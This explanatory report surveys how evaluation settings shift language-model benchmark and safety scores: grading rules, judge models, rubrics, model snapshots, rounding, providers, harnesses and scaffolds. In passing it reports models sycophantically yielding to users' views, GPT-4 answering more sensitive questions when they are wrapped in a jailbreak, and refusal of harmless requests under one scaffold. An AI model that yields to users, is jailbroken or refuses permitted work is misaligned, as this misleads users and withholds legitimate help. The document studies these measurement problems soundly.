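*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby et al., 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. On one benchmark, Google's Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when graded by option probabilities and 45.7% when the harness extracted a letter from its text. Qwen3.6 scored higher with text extraction, at 85.9% compared with 59.2% by probabilities. Among the eight models whose two scores differed, the median gap was only 2.8 points.

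Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found the same mix of small differences and rare large drops. The same model scored between 75.2% and 77.2% in three MMLU setups, two that used written answers and one that used probabilities. It scored 21.1% in a fourth, which measured the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position of the reply, although the model's chat format did not reliably put the answer there.

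Many commercial providers do not let customers see token probabilities. An evaluator who scores downloadable models by token probabilities and commercial ones by their generated text is therefore comparing scoring methods as well as models.

### Finding the answer in the text

Extracting an answer by searching for a pattern can miss a right answer or pick up the wrong text. Verma saved Qwen3-8B's replies to the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set and scored them with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.4%, and taking the number after the marker "####" gave 87.9%. A looser search for phrases such as "answer is", or for a closing equation, gave 54.6% because it often matched an intermediate step. The first two rules are both reasonable, but their scores differ by 2.5 points.

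An error in answer extraction or grading is easy to find if the model's replies are saved, since anyone can regrade them without running the model again. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) was published with all its raw prompts and predictions, partly for this reason.

Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, describe a case from AuditKIT, their evaluation library. Three downloadable models labelled 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. When the harness compared each whole reply with the label, Llama-3.1-8B scored 93%, Qwen2.5-14B 90% and Llama-2-13B 58%. When it instead searched the same replies for the label, the scores were 93%, 96% and 91%. Qwen2.5-14B overtook Llama-3.1-8B, but that could easily be chance, since a 3-point gap on 100 sentences is about one standard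 error. The change for Llama-2-13B, which went from 35 points behind Llama-3.1-8B to 2 points behind, is much less likely to be chance.

### Unreadable replies

Parseability is the share of replies from which the harness can extract any answer. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured how parseability changes with the format a prompt requests. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks in five formats, including plain text, labelled fields and JSON. Five runs of each question in each format gave 140,000 replies. The index is the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy across the formats.

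Averaged over the benchmarks, the index was 76 points for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B. Under the JSON format, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with a code fence, the punctuation that marks the start of computer code, although the prompt had forbidden this. The harness could read only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%.

Across all combinations of model, benchmark and format, parseability and accuracy had a correlation of 0.825. Mehta takes this, with a regression that controls for model, benchmark and format, as evidence that parseability explains most of the effect of format. The link is partly built into the marking, however. The harness counted unreadable replies as wrong, so

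accuracy = parseability × accuracy among readable replies

and accuracy has to fall when parseability does, even if the unreadable replies were wrong anyway. Mehta also capped every reply at 24 tokens, including under the format that asked for written reasoning, which would make some replies unreadable for another reason. The data show convincingly that unreadable replies and low scores go together, but not how many of the unreadable replies held a right answer.

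How the grading code handles unreadable replies is also a setting. On one benchmark in the audit by Berriche and colleagues, the official code drops these replies from the total. Gemma-4 gave two readable replies out of 1,000, both correct, and so scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 gives 0.2%. After the auditors standardized the prompt, the decoding settings and the answer extraction, the model scored 70.9%.

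A developer could let readers bound this problem by publishing the share of replies that the harness could not read. If the harness counts unreadable replies as wrong and marks the readable ones correctly, a model with a score of S and an unreadable share of U answered between S and S + U of the questions correctly. For a score of 80% with 1% unreadable, that range is 80% to 81%. The bound does not cover misread replies, such as those in which Verma's loose search took a number from the working.

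Some evaluators argue that a reply should count against the model if no answer can be extracted from it, because following instructions is a skill. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that extraction failed on 98% of Gemma-3-4B's Korean replies and 13% of its English ones, and attributes the difference partly to the model's ability in Korean. But an improved Korean extraction rule brought the failure rate below 15% for every model, which suggests that the first rule caused most of the failures.

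Collapses like these are uncommon in current models. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, the extraction rule changed the scores of eight models, by a median of 1.3 points. The largest change was 79.7 points, for Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model that scored 0.3% when its whole reply had to match the answer key and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

### Prompt sensitivity as a scoring artefact

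A rigid grading rule can change a model's score when a new prompt changes only the form of its replies. *Flaw or Artifact?* tested how much of the known sensitivity to prompts arises this way. It evaluated four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. Each model was tested under 12 prompt templates, which GPT-4o had produced by paraphrasing. The templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the way they asked for a reply. The paper compared conventional grading, which used option probabilities for the three multiple-choice benchmarks and extraction rules for two of the others, with grading by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged the written replies.

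On ARC Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional marking, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the judge marked the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The average rank correlation between templates for the four downloadable models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave every model an accuracy within a point of the first judge's.

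To check the judge's marking, people marked one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, or 600 replies per benchmark. Their majority verdicts closely matched the judge's. On ARC Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same verdict under every template.

This is strong evidence that poor scoring inflated some of the older results, but it does not show that a judge is necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a rule with symbolic checking gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge. For multiple-choice questions, the experiment switched from probabilities to written replies at the same time as it switched from a rule to a judge. A careful search for the answer letter in those replies might have worked nearly as well.

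The prompt still had an effect on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, using the judge raised the rank correlation for the four downloadable models from 0.15 to only 0.50. Human graders gave Gemma-2-9B's replies the same verdict under all 12 templates for just 52% of the questions, so on the rest the answer itself changed between right and wrong. A small model probably guesses often on such a hard test, and guesses change easily.

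All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the comparison behind the main claim on multiple-choice tests uses only the four small ones. Romanou and colleagues found losses in a more recent model, GPT-5, when they paraphrased questions, but the cause is unclear.

If prompt sensitivity does come from the scoring rule, then a report most needs to state that rule, and omitting the prompt template becomes less serious. A reader who knows that a competent judge marked an easy test can largely ignore a missing template, because the wording would have moved the score by about a point. But if the report gives neither the template nor the scoring rule, the reader cannot tell whether the wording moved the score by half a point or by 60.

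### Choosing the judge

Using a judge can reorder models as much as changing an extraction rule can. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, graded the same replies from 12 models to 406 questions on Indian financial regulation twice, once with a series of text and number matches and once with a judge for everything except the yes/no questions. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.27, which with only 12 models is not significantly different from zero. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under text matching, but the judge accepted 93 of the 99 replies that matching had rejected outside the yes/no questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from tenth under matching to first under the judge.

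Some of this reordering is probably noise from the judge. The judge scored all 12 models between 87.2% and 94.8%, so small errors could move a model several places. The judge, Microsoft's phi4-mini, has only 3.8 billion parameters and agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 80% of the 874 replies that both marked.

A bad judge model can distort a score far more. Jo and colleagues had five models grade Qwen3-32B's answers to general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, using the same grading instructions. The score was 3.1% with Qwen3-32B as judge and 93.9% with a version of Llama 8B. People checked 100 grades from each of these two judges. Qwen3-32B had rejected 43 of the 51 answers that people accepted, while the Llama judge had accepted 64 answers that people rejected. The judges in *Flaw or Artifact?*, by contrast, agreed closely with each other and with people. Because judges differ this much,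 a result is almost uninterpretable if the report says only that a "judge model" graded the answers and doesn't name the model.

### Gaps in the rubric

Many open-ended tasks, including many safety tests, have no answer key, so the judge receives a rubric, a list of criteria for a good reply. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies rubrics that have no rule for resolving conflicts between criteria. In its example, a user asks how to get to campus. Reply A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while Reply B picks one way and stays under the word limit. Each reply meets a different two of the four criteria, and the rubric gives no weights. If A's two criteria are weighted 0.35 each and B's 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes B win by the same margin.

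Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, 200 pairs of replies with this kind of conflict, each in both orders. When the instructions gave no rule for resolving conflicts, the model named a winner in 176 of 400 cases, and in 119 of those it did not state the assumption its choice required. When it was instructed to leave conflicts undecided, it never named a winner. The required output format also changed, so the rule may not account for all of the difference.

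Smaller judges sometimes applied a majority rule that their instructions explicitly banned. Six downloadable models without reasoning named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Whenever one of them chose the same reply in both orders, that reply met more of the criteria.

An explicit rule also cannot fix disagreement about how replies rate on each criterion. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of real replies on which four human raters agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness pointed in different directions. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid cases. It followed the rule each time but rated the replies differently from the human raters on at least one criterion. To reproduce such a score, an outsider would need the judge's name, its full instructions, the rule for conflicts and its ratings on each criterion.

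## Model version, serving provider and compute budget

A report can name every model, including the judge, and still leave readers unsure which versions were run. A product name is often an alias that the developer can move to a new snapshot at any time, so two people who test it a month apart may be testing different models. The scores in a launch report may also come from a checkpoint saved during development. If the developer then trains it further, customers never get the model that was tested. A provider may also sell a compressed copy, with its weights stored at lower precision, under the original name.

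A reader who knows the alias and the test date can sometimes work out the snapshot from the developer's release notes. However, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 18.4% of the full-text papers it audited state that date.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

By the summer of 2023, many users suspected that GPT-4 had deteriorated since its launch. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and its results seemed to confirm this. On 500 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

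The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the 500 numbers in the test were all prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". They tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. GPT-4's March snapshot called almost every number prime, and its June snapshot called almost every number composite. Even when the model listed the divisors to check, it usually answered without checking them. On an equal mix of primes and composites, both snapshots would have scored close to 50%, and the 95-point fall in accuracy would have almost disappeared.

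The fall in the coding score came from formatting. Chen and colleagues prompted the model for code only, but the June snapshot put its programs inside code fences, which the grading site rejected. In a revised version of the paper, they removed the extra text and regraded the same replies.

| Marking rule | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply exactly as returned | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
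| Extra text removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4's coding score fell by 42 points under the strict rule and rose by 18 under the other. With only 50 problems, chance could barely explain the rise and could not plausibly explain the fall. Both rules are defensible. A company whose software runs the replies directly would care about the code fences, while someone who wants to know whether GPT-4 had become worse at programming would not. A reader who saw only the two strict scores would probably conclude that the model had lost skill.

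The same problem can also exaggerate progress. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 inside an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, and its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% between the snapshots. In at least one case, the March snapshot found the right answer, but the agent's software could not parse the reply.

Some of the changes between snapshots were real. The June version of GPT-4 often did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its average reply to the prime questions shrank from 821 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this and describe it as a change in behaviour (what a model does with a given prompt) rather than capability (what it could do with a suitable one). Developers adjust behaviour often and cheaply through fine-tuning, which is further training after the main run.

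GPT-4 also became less likely to answer sensitive questions, directly answering 21 of 100 in March and 5 in June. When Chen and colleagues wrapped the questions in a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, the number fell from 78 to 31. For GPT-3.5, the number rose slightly on the plain questions, from 2 to 8. People labelled all the replies by hand, so an extraction rule cannot explain these differences. A safety result for "GPT-4" from mid-2023 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which snapshot was tested.

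Chen and colleagues also checked whether chance could explain such changes. On a survey of opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the March and June snapshots. When they ran the same snapshot twice, 2.8% of the answers differed for March and 7.0% for June.

### Why one snapshot gives different answers

Replies to identical requests differ even at zero temperature because computers round numbers. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only about two or three significant digits. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is 1.0078. Suppose a computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 + 0.0016, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1.

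For each token, a language model adds up a huge number of terms in an order that depends on the type of graphics processor (GPU), the number of GPUs and how many requests the software handles together. Changing the order changes the result slightly, which matters when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two replies continued with different words, and everything after that point could differ too.

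Yuan and colleagues ran four downloadable models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at zero temperature on 12 hardware setups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of the score across the setups, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition mathematics problems and MATH500 has 500. FP32 is a 32-bit format with much finer rounding.

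| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The size of the test explains much of the gap between the AIME'24 and MATH500 figures. Suppose a model has probability pᵢ of answering question i correctly on a given run, and the n questions are independent. Then

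standard deviation of one run's score = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n ≤ 1/(2√n)

For 30 questions the upper limit is 9.1 points, reached only if the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. For 500 questions it is 2.2 points. The largest figure in the table is therefore about the maximum that random variation can produce. Reasoning models are more affected because they write thousands of tokens, which gives small differences more chances to change the answer.

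Averaging K runs divides the standard deviation by √K. When Yuan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 in BF16, the spread between setups for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 was 1.7 points with 16 runs per setup and 0.4 points with 64. With 64 runs, the spread was larger in FP32 (0.7 points) than in BF16, so most of the remaining spread was probably sampling noise.

Evaluators can remove nearly all of the rounding problem by computing in FP32, but this doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a method that uses less memory by storing weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 only for the calculation. Evaluators who use a commercial provider usually cannot choose either method.

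More recently, Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on identical hardware. Between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs, depending on the model and test. These figures count any difference in the text, even between replies that contain the same answer. Neither study tested large models at scale, so the size of the effect on the best current models is uncertain.

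### Seeds and temperature on 30 questions

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) examines how such variation has affected claims of progress in mathematics and lists the published settings of 21 downloadable reasoning models. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of runs behind each AIME'24 score from 1 to 64.

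They then tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and changed one factor at a time:

- The random seed, which is the number that starts the software's random draws, moved scores by 5 to 15 points over 20 runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues call these figures standard deviations, but 15 points is well above the 9.1-point limit for 30 independent questions, so the larger ones are probably ranges.
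- Temperatures between 0 and 1 changed a model's average score by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy and more variation.
- The top-p setting changed it by up to 8 points.
- Five computer clusters gave AIME'24 scores up to 8 points apart for one small model and 6 points apart for another.

Several papers had reported that reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) improved the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. In the retests, those improvements fell within the original model's variation between runs. The missing information was mostly the number of runs and the spread between them. A 4-point gain from one run on 30 questions is unproven even if every other setting is known. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least 10 runs on tests this small, which by the formula above brings the standard deviation below 3 points.

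Run-to-run noise matters much less on larger tests and on tests where most answers stay the same. For the safety benchmark AILuminate, Messing attributes less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score to differences between repeated calls, and finds that temperature has a negligible effect. His design averaged over many calls, so a single pass would be somewhat noisier. Noise also varied by topic, and was about 30 times greater for replies on sex crimes than for specialized advice. Scores for individual topics may therefore need repeated runs even if the overall score does not.

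### The provider

Any company with enough hardware can serve a model whose weights are downloadable. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on models including gpt-oss 120B, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking through several providers, four times each, and kept everything else the same. Every model's score varied with the provider, some more than others.

Many of the differences came from faults in the service. Some providers returned empty replies or cut replies off before the requested length. Others applied a lower token limit than they advertised, even when the request set a higher one. Gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA Diamond questions, and several providers did not allow that many. New models were affected most, with more problems on GLM-4.6 than on the older Qwen3. This is awkward for evaluators, who want to test a model as soon as it comes out.

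Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong, which it does not normally do for its published scores. The experiment therefore shows the differences an evaluator would see without checking for errors and rerunning the failed questions. Doing so would make the differences smaller, but a check for error messages would miss replies that the provider had cut short without reporting an error.

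Even a complete list of settings can mislead readers if a setting doesn't reach the model correctly. This happened when Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on Amazon's Bedrock service through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many providers. The reasoning-effort setting was not passed on correctly, and the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. An evaluator could have reported "high effort" in good faith for a run that did not use it. They could probably have detected the fault by checking average reply lengths, since higher effort normally produces longer replies.

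The programming interface can also change a score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on a coding benchmark from its newer Responses interface, and the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of agents that talk to simulated customers. Both figures come from the developers, who have a reason to recommend their own interfaces.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a provider serves a compressed copy of a model. Epoch AI notes that detection methods exist, but they require a correctly installed local copy of the model, knowledge of the provider's software and access to settings such as the random seed, which many providers do not offer.

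### Token limits, tools and memory

A compute budget includes the number of tokens, attempts, tool calls and minutes that a model may use. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked 11 models to convert a prompt into structured data. Eight returned invalid output with a limit of 1,500 tokens, but all 11 succeeded when the limit was 8,000. Sarkar tried only one prompt, but the pattern matches that of the Gemini 3.1 Pro run spoiled by a 2,048-token cap.

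An earlier version of Sarkar's study concluded that models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were inaccessible. Sarkar withdrew this conclusion after noticing that the test software abandoned every request after 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure. The time limit most likely caused the failures, but Sarkar could not confirm this because the provider had since retired the models.

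Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moves Kimi K2 Thinking's score by 15 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. GPT-5's score moves by up to 11 points. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and a leading commercial product, such as Claude Code, to find out how much a model can do.

Agents also need a working computer environment, and setting one up can fail. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. Because OpenAI disclosed this number, readers can easily bound the effect of the omission. A model that solved 70% of the 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it could solve.

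### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

An agent's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark can depend heavily on what the harness lets it remember. The benchmark puts models into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and compares the number of actions they need with a human baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead, as its own products do, the score rose to 38.3% and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

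ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, replied that it uses one setup without provider-specific features to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder reported that the disagreement was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked some features. ARC Prize now publishes scores from two harnesses. Its standard harness is the same for every provider and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores at each level of reasoning effort, on games that are not fully public.

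| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness and by about 3 points with the adapter. A reader who does not know which harness produced a score therefore cannot tell whether an unreported effort level matters. At maximum effort, the adapter run cost about $17,000 and the standard run about $26,000, so the adapter's advantage did not come from extra spending.

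In November 2026 the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal points out in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that it did so only with the provider adapter. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

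Both scores are valid. The 100% measures the model with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it, which is closer to what customers use. The 70.3% is better for comparison with another company's result on the same standard harness, although a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness removes that reasoning. If one report gave only "ARC-AGI-3: 100%" for this model and another gave 75% for a rival on the standard harness, readers would wrongly conclude that this model scores higher than the rival under matched conditions.

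### Retired models

A reader can sometimes recover a missing prompt or scoring rule by rerunning the model, but not after the model is withdrawn. OpenAI's early GPT-4 snapshots lasted only a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Sarkar measured models through one commercial provider between 30 May and 11 June 2026 and queried them again on 17 August. By then, ten of the fifteen models named in the study were no longer available, including four of the eight in its main results table. The provider had retired them in two batches, on 16 June and 15 July.

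Sarkar tested models with downloadable weights, so other researchers may still be able to run copies of them, which is impossible with a closed commercial model once its developer withdraws it. But Sarkar could not verify which weights the provider had used for the original requests, because the provider accepted a model's name and returned only text. If the provider had replaced a model during the study without announcing it, the change would have looked the same as ordinary variation between runs.

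Sarkar saved 293 raw outputs, so anyone can still check part of the study by recomputing how much the replies varied and how many were correct. But the saved outputs cannot show how a retired model would have responded to another prompt, a higher token limit or more reasoning effort.

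## How configuration changes measured safety

Most of the experiments described so far measured skill. Safety tests have the same settings, but the settings affect their scores differently. Current models respond safely to most test items, so the differences between models come from a few borderline replies. A judge model or a refusal-detection program often classifies replies as safe or unsafe. People may also check a safety score against a threshold, for example when deciding whether to release a model. A small shift in the score can then change the decision even if nobody is comparing models.

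When Messing had judge models grade replies to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, the judges rated 94% of the replies safe overall and disagreed mainly about the rest. If a more lenient judge accepted a third of the remaining 6%, the score would rise from 94% to 96% and the failure rate would fall by a third, even though the replies were the same.

### The same items in two formats

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested how much safety scores depend on the way an evaluator questions a model. The main study covered six models as they stood in February 2026: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. It used four safety tests:

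- BBQ: 800 multiple-choice questions that check for social stereotypes. In some of them, the passage doesn't contain the answer and the right choice is "unknown".
- TruthfulQA: 817 multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions.
- Sycophancy: 500 multiple-choice opinion questions in which the user's stated views push the model towards one answer. The score is the share of replies that resist.
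- XSTest and OR-Bench: 500 requests, of which a model should answer 375 and refuse 125.

Each model answered the items directly and through three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored evaluations after exclusions. The largest excluded group was 2,000 sycophancy records meant for Gemini 3 Pro, which Gringras found had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A separate experiment of 4,400 runs compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same 220 items, using every model except Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered both versions directly and through a simple scaffold that showed the full question to three workers and combined their answers. The scaffold barely changed the totals, so the table combines direct and scaffolded results. MMLU and a short quiz about AI are controls that don't measure safety.

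| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Removing the answer options raised all three safety scores by about 5 to 20 points but lowered the MMLU score. As with the scoring rules for MMLU, no fixed correction would work. The evidence is better for sycophancy, where all five models scored higher on the open-ended version, than for TruthfulQA, where the gap amounts to 17 of 300 answers to only 30 questions and could be chance.

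The two versions also had different graders. A rule extracted the multiple-choice answers, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the open-ended ones. If that judge was lenient, part of the gap comes from the grading rather than the missing options. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 of the open-ended BBQ grades and found none too lenient, but no person regraded the open-ended replies. Gringras therefore treats the gap as a difference between two ways of measuring, not as a change in how safe the models are. The combined effect still matters when comparing published scores, because an evaluator who switches to open-ended questions usually has to switch graders too.

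On BBQ, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions cut the failure rate from 5.7% to 0.8%. If a developer required a score of at least 95% before release, GPT-5.2 (90.0%) and Llama 4 Maverick (94.2%) would fail the multiple-choice version, but all five models would pass the open-ended one, where the lowest score was 97.5%.

### One scaffold, opposite effects

Two of the three scaffolds in the main study made little difference on average. In ReAct, the model reasons and uses simple tools in a loop. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first answer, which the model may then revise. Each scaffold lowered the share of safe replies by 0.8 points from a baseline of 75.9%. Gringras had decided in advance that effects within 2 points were too small to affect a deployment decision. Some individual results changed much more, such as GPT-5.2's BBQ score,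 which fell by 11.9 points with the multi-agent scaffold.

The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the average by 7.3 points. The model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each in a separate worker call, then combines the answers. The final call receives the whole question, but each worker call receives only its own part. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs. The original question contained markers for answer options in 75 of them, but the input at any given worker position contained them in at most five.

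He then reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions with the answer options added to every worker's prompt. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4 Maverick. The new prompt also told workers to consider the options, so that instruction may have contributed. Much of the apparent loss of safety probably still arose because workers were answering multiple-choice questions without seeing the choices. The effect of map-reduce also depended on the test, as it lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points but raised scores on the refusal test by 8.4 points.

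On sycophancy, map-reduce raised the average by only 0.4 points, because large changes in individual models cancelled out. The table shows the share of replies that resisted the user's view. The 70-item columns come from the format experiment and the 500-item columns from the main study.

| Model | Multiple choice, 70 items | Open-ended, 70 items | Direct, 500 items | Map-reduce, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
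| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | 11.0% | 29.8% |

Under the map-reduce scaffold, Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 Maverick gained 18.8 on the same items, so Opus's lead shrank from 38 points to 2.4. The scaffold's effect depended heavily on the model, so knowing its average effect would not help a reader correct either score.

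The sub-questions may explain part of it. Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions on 50.4% of items, compared with 25.8% for Llama's. Opus resisted the user's view on 18.7% of the items with such a mention and 46.0% of those without one. But the two groups contain different items, so the mentions may not have caused this difference.

Format may also affect which model ranks higher. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 15 points on the 70 multiple-choice items and trailed it by 15 on the open-ended versions. However, Opus led by 6.5 points on the main study's 500 items, which were also multiple-choice. The ranking therefore seems to depend on the choice of items as well as the format, and 70 items are too few to separate the two effects.

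Opus 4.6 was also the main model Gringras used to build the evaluation software, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy items. Small decisions about prompt layout or answer extraction could therefore have favoured Opus. Without Opus, the average loss under map-reduce was 5.6 points instead of 7.3, so the main result does not depend on Opus. Its scores will remain less certain until someone repeats the study with independently built software.

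### Detecting refusals

Some evaluators count refusals with a keyword classifier, a program that searches replies for phrases such as "I can't help". It can miss refusals that are worded unusually and misclassify a long discussion that ends in a refusal as partial compliance. Gringras departed from the original plan by using such a classifier in an earlier version of the study, and later regraded the replies with Gemini 3 Flash.

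The new grades changed four of five exploratory findings. Under the keyword classifier, DeepSeek V3.2 appeared to soften by 14.2 points on borderline requests, but under the judge it moved 3.6 points the other way. The classifier found leaked information in 39.3% of 407 intermediate replies, while the judge found it in 4.4%. A 28.6-point fall in one measure of agreement disappeared, and a distinction between types of safety behaviour became less clear. Only the fall in refusals of harmless requests under map-reduce stayed about the same, at 15.3 points with keywords and 13.7 with the judge. The five findings are not a random sample, so the four-in-five rate may not apply to keyword classifiers in general. But readers of the earlier version who did not know how it counted refusals could not have anticipated these changes.

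Multiple-choice safety tests don't need a refusal classifier, but the rule for extracting answers can still distort their scores. Llama 4 Maverick often reasoned at length before answering. Taking the last valid answer in its reply instead of the first raised its BBQ score from 76.7% to 93.0%.

In a side test of three agent frameworks, Gringras found that the software had left the answer options out of the prompts for BBQ, a bias benchmark. Without "unknown" as an option, the models never chose it, which looked like severe bias. He discovered the omission only by reading the exact text the models had received.

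### How much judges disagree

Using a judge model in place of keywords raises the question of which judge to use. Researchers often measure agreement between two graders with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of replies on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters for safety tests because most replies are safe. If two graders each passed 94% of replies at random, they would agree on 0.94² + 0.06², or 88.7%, of them. Actual agreement of 94% would then give a kappa of only 0.47.

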